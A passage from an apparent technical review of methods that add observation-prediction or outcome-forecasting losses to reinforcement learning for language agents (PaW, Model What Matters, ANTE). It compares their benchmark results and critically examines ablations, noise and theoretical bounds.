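Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, found that plain log loss hurt performance. Their method, PaW, adds a loss on the next observation to GRPO in two simulated environments, a household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Unlike ECHO, PaW applies this loss only to the 75% of steps at which the agent was least sure what to do, and lowers its weight as the agent succeeds more often. It also replaces log loss with a loss of 1 − p when the model gives the true token a probability p of at most 0.2, and zero otherwise. Very unlikely tokens, such as random product codes, therefore hardly change the model, whereas under log loss they change it the most.

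| Training (1.5-billion-parameter model) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with ordinary log loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with observations shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The shuffled and random targets show that most of the gain came from learning which observation follows which action. But PaW's loss isn't strictly proper, so the sufficiency proofs, which assume zero excess log loss, don't apply to it and can't explain its success. In the green-door example, an encoder that merges two equally common histories leads to predicted probabilities of 0.55 for green and 0.45 for red. Both are above 0.2, so the loss is zero even though the encoder has discarded the difference between the histories.

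The failure of log loss here doesn't contradict ECHO's results. PaW's weight on the loss can be as high as 1, twenty times ECHO's, and ECHO also failed when its weight was too high. The effects of the loss and its weight are hard to separate in these experiments.

The prediction loss helped most where agents trained with GRPO alone almost never earned a reward. This happened in WebShop with a different starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, where GRPO ended at a 4.0% success rate and PaW reached 62.2%. Learning to predict the shop's pages apparently made the agent competent enough to start earning rewards, which GRPO could then use to improve it.

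### Predicting part of the observation

An agent may learn more from predicting less of the environment's output if much of that output is irrelevant to the task. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, tested this on question answering with a search engine and on WebShop. Their method splits each observation into sentences or blocks of a web page and calculates how probable the agent's actual next response would have been if it had seen only that piece. The agent then learns to predict only the pieces for which this probability is clearly above average. The method also reduces the loss for pieces the agent already predicts well.

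Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two main models, answered 18.9% of the questions that require several searches when trained with GRPO alone. Adding ECHO's loss on the full observation lowered this to 17.7%, while predicting only the selected pieces raised it to 22.1%. With the 8B model, predicting the full observation raised the score from 35.8% to 38.2%, and predicting only the selected pieces raised it to 40.5%. In an ablation on the smaller model, selection alone reached 21.7% and weighting alone 20.3%, which suggests that selection mattered more than weighting.

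The evidence that full-observation prediction hurts is weaker than the evidence that selection helps. The score of 17.7% is an average over four tests, one of which has only 125 questions. The model trained with ECHO's loss answered five fewer of those correctly than the model trained with GRPO alone, which accounts for most of the difference in average score.

The selection rule also has a weakness, which Ran and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps the parts of the observation that agree with the agent's next response, which aren't necessarily the parts that should have influenced that response. If the agent overlooks a clue, the rule tends to drop it from the training target, whereas log loss on the full observation keeps it.

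### Forecasting the result of a check

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, reduce the target much further. Their agents repair software by editing files and running tests. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. The forecast states whether the check that the action runs will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will finish without an error. With six possible outcomes, the target contains at most 2.6 bits per step, however long the terminal output is.

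In ANTE, the agent sees its whole history when it writes the forecast, so the forecast can use information that is missing from the summary. No reinforcement-learning signal trains the summary directly. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that the summary is informative.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions with forecasts added. Reinforcement learning then combines the reward for solving the task, a log loss on the forecasts, and Belief-Anchored Policy Optimization (BAPO), a method for assigning credit to single steps. BAPO rewards the agent for trusting a forecast that turns out right, penalizes it for trusting a wrong one, and slightly penalizes it for abstaining. It then compares steps that made the same forecast in different attempts at the same task, and gives more credit to those followed by better decisions about trust.

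#### Ranking actions by forecast

Ge and colleagues also bound how much an agent can lose by choosing the action with the best forecast. Suppose it compares several candidate actions, and each possible outcome has a score between 0 and U. Let δ be the largest excess log loss, in bits, among the forecasts for the candidates. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score under its forecasts. Compared with the truly best candidate, it then loses at most:

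loss of expected score ≤ U × √(2 ln 2 × δ)

With U = 1 and δ = 0.02 bits, the limit is 0.17. The formula matches Suwandi's planning bound, with δ in place of the coverage coefficient times the excess loss of a whole episode. This formula needs no coverage coefficient because it assumes accurate forecasts for every candidate, including actions the agent has never tried, but the prediction loss trains the agent only on actions it carried out. The bound also covers only the score of a single step's immediate outcome, so it doesn't limit the harm if an edit passes this check and breaks something later.

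ANTE uses its forecasts this way after training. If the agent abstains or predicts a failure, it samples three alternative actions, ranks all four by their written forecasts and carries out the best. This raised the success rate by 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and used about 31% more tokens at 7 billion. Ranking is limited because a written forecast names one outcome and gives no probability. For example, if the agent abstains on an action that would pass its check with probability 0.6, and an alternative would pass with probability 0.9, both forecasts are "pass", so the agent keeps the original action.

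#### How much comes from the prediction loss

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, ANTE raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 25.0% to 57.2%. Most of this gain has nothing to do with forecasting. A matched agent, trained on the same sessions and with the same reinforcement learning but without the summary, forecast and decision, reached 51.0%. The remaining 6.2 points split as follows:

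| Model size | Matched baseline | Forecasts and prediction loss, no BAPO | Full ANTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 24.4% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| 14 billion | 41.8% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| 32 billion | 51.0% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

At 32 billion parameters, forecasting added 3.2 points and BAPO another 3.0. At the smaller sizes, BAPO contributed more than forecasting. Forecasting contributed more for a 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the baseline solved 18.0% of tasks, ANTE without BAPO 22.5%, and full ANTE 24.7%.

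Even the 3.2 points are an upper estimate of the prediction loss's effect, because the version without BAPO, unlike the baseline, also makes the agent write a summary and a forecast before every action, which might help by itself. Another baseline, which wrote a summary of past steps but no forecast, reached 52.4% at 32 billion parameters, so writing the summary may explain up to about 1.4 of the 3.2 points. The noise is also large relative to these differences, since the full agent's score had a standard error of 1.1 points over three runs.

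During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model's forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% on steps where a check passed or failed. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's model of the software improved. But some of the rise may be because more checks probably pass as the agent gets better at repairs, which makes "pass" a safer guess. A fairer measure would compare the forecasts with a rule that always predicts the more common result.

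These results don't settle whether a small set of outcomes is a better target than the full output. Ge and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter agent scored higher than ECHO on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but their model started much stronger. It solved 16.9% of the tasks before any of this training, while ECHO's best result came from a model that began at 4.3%.
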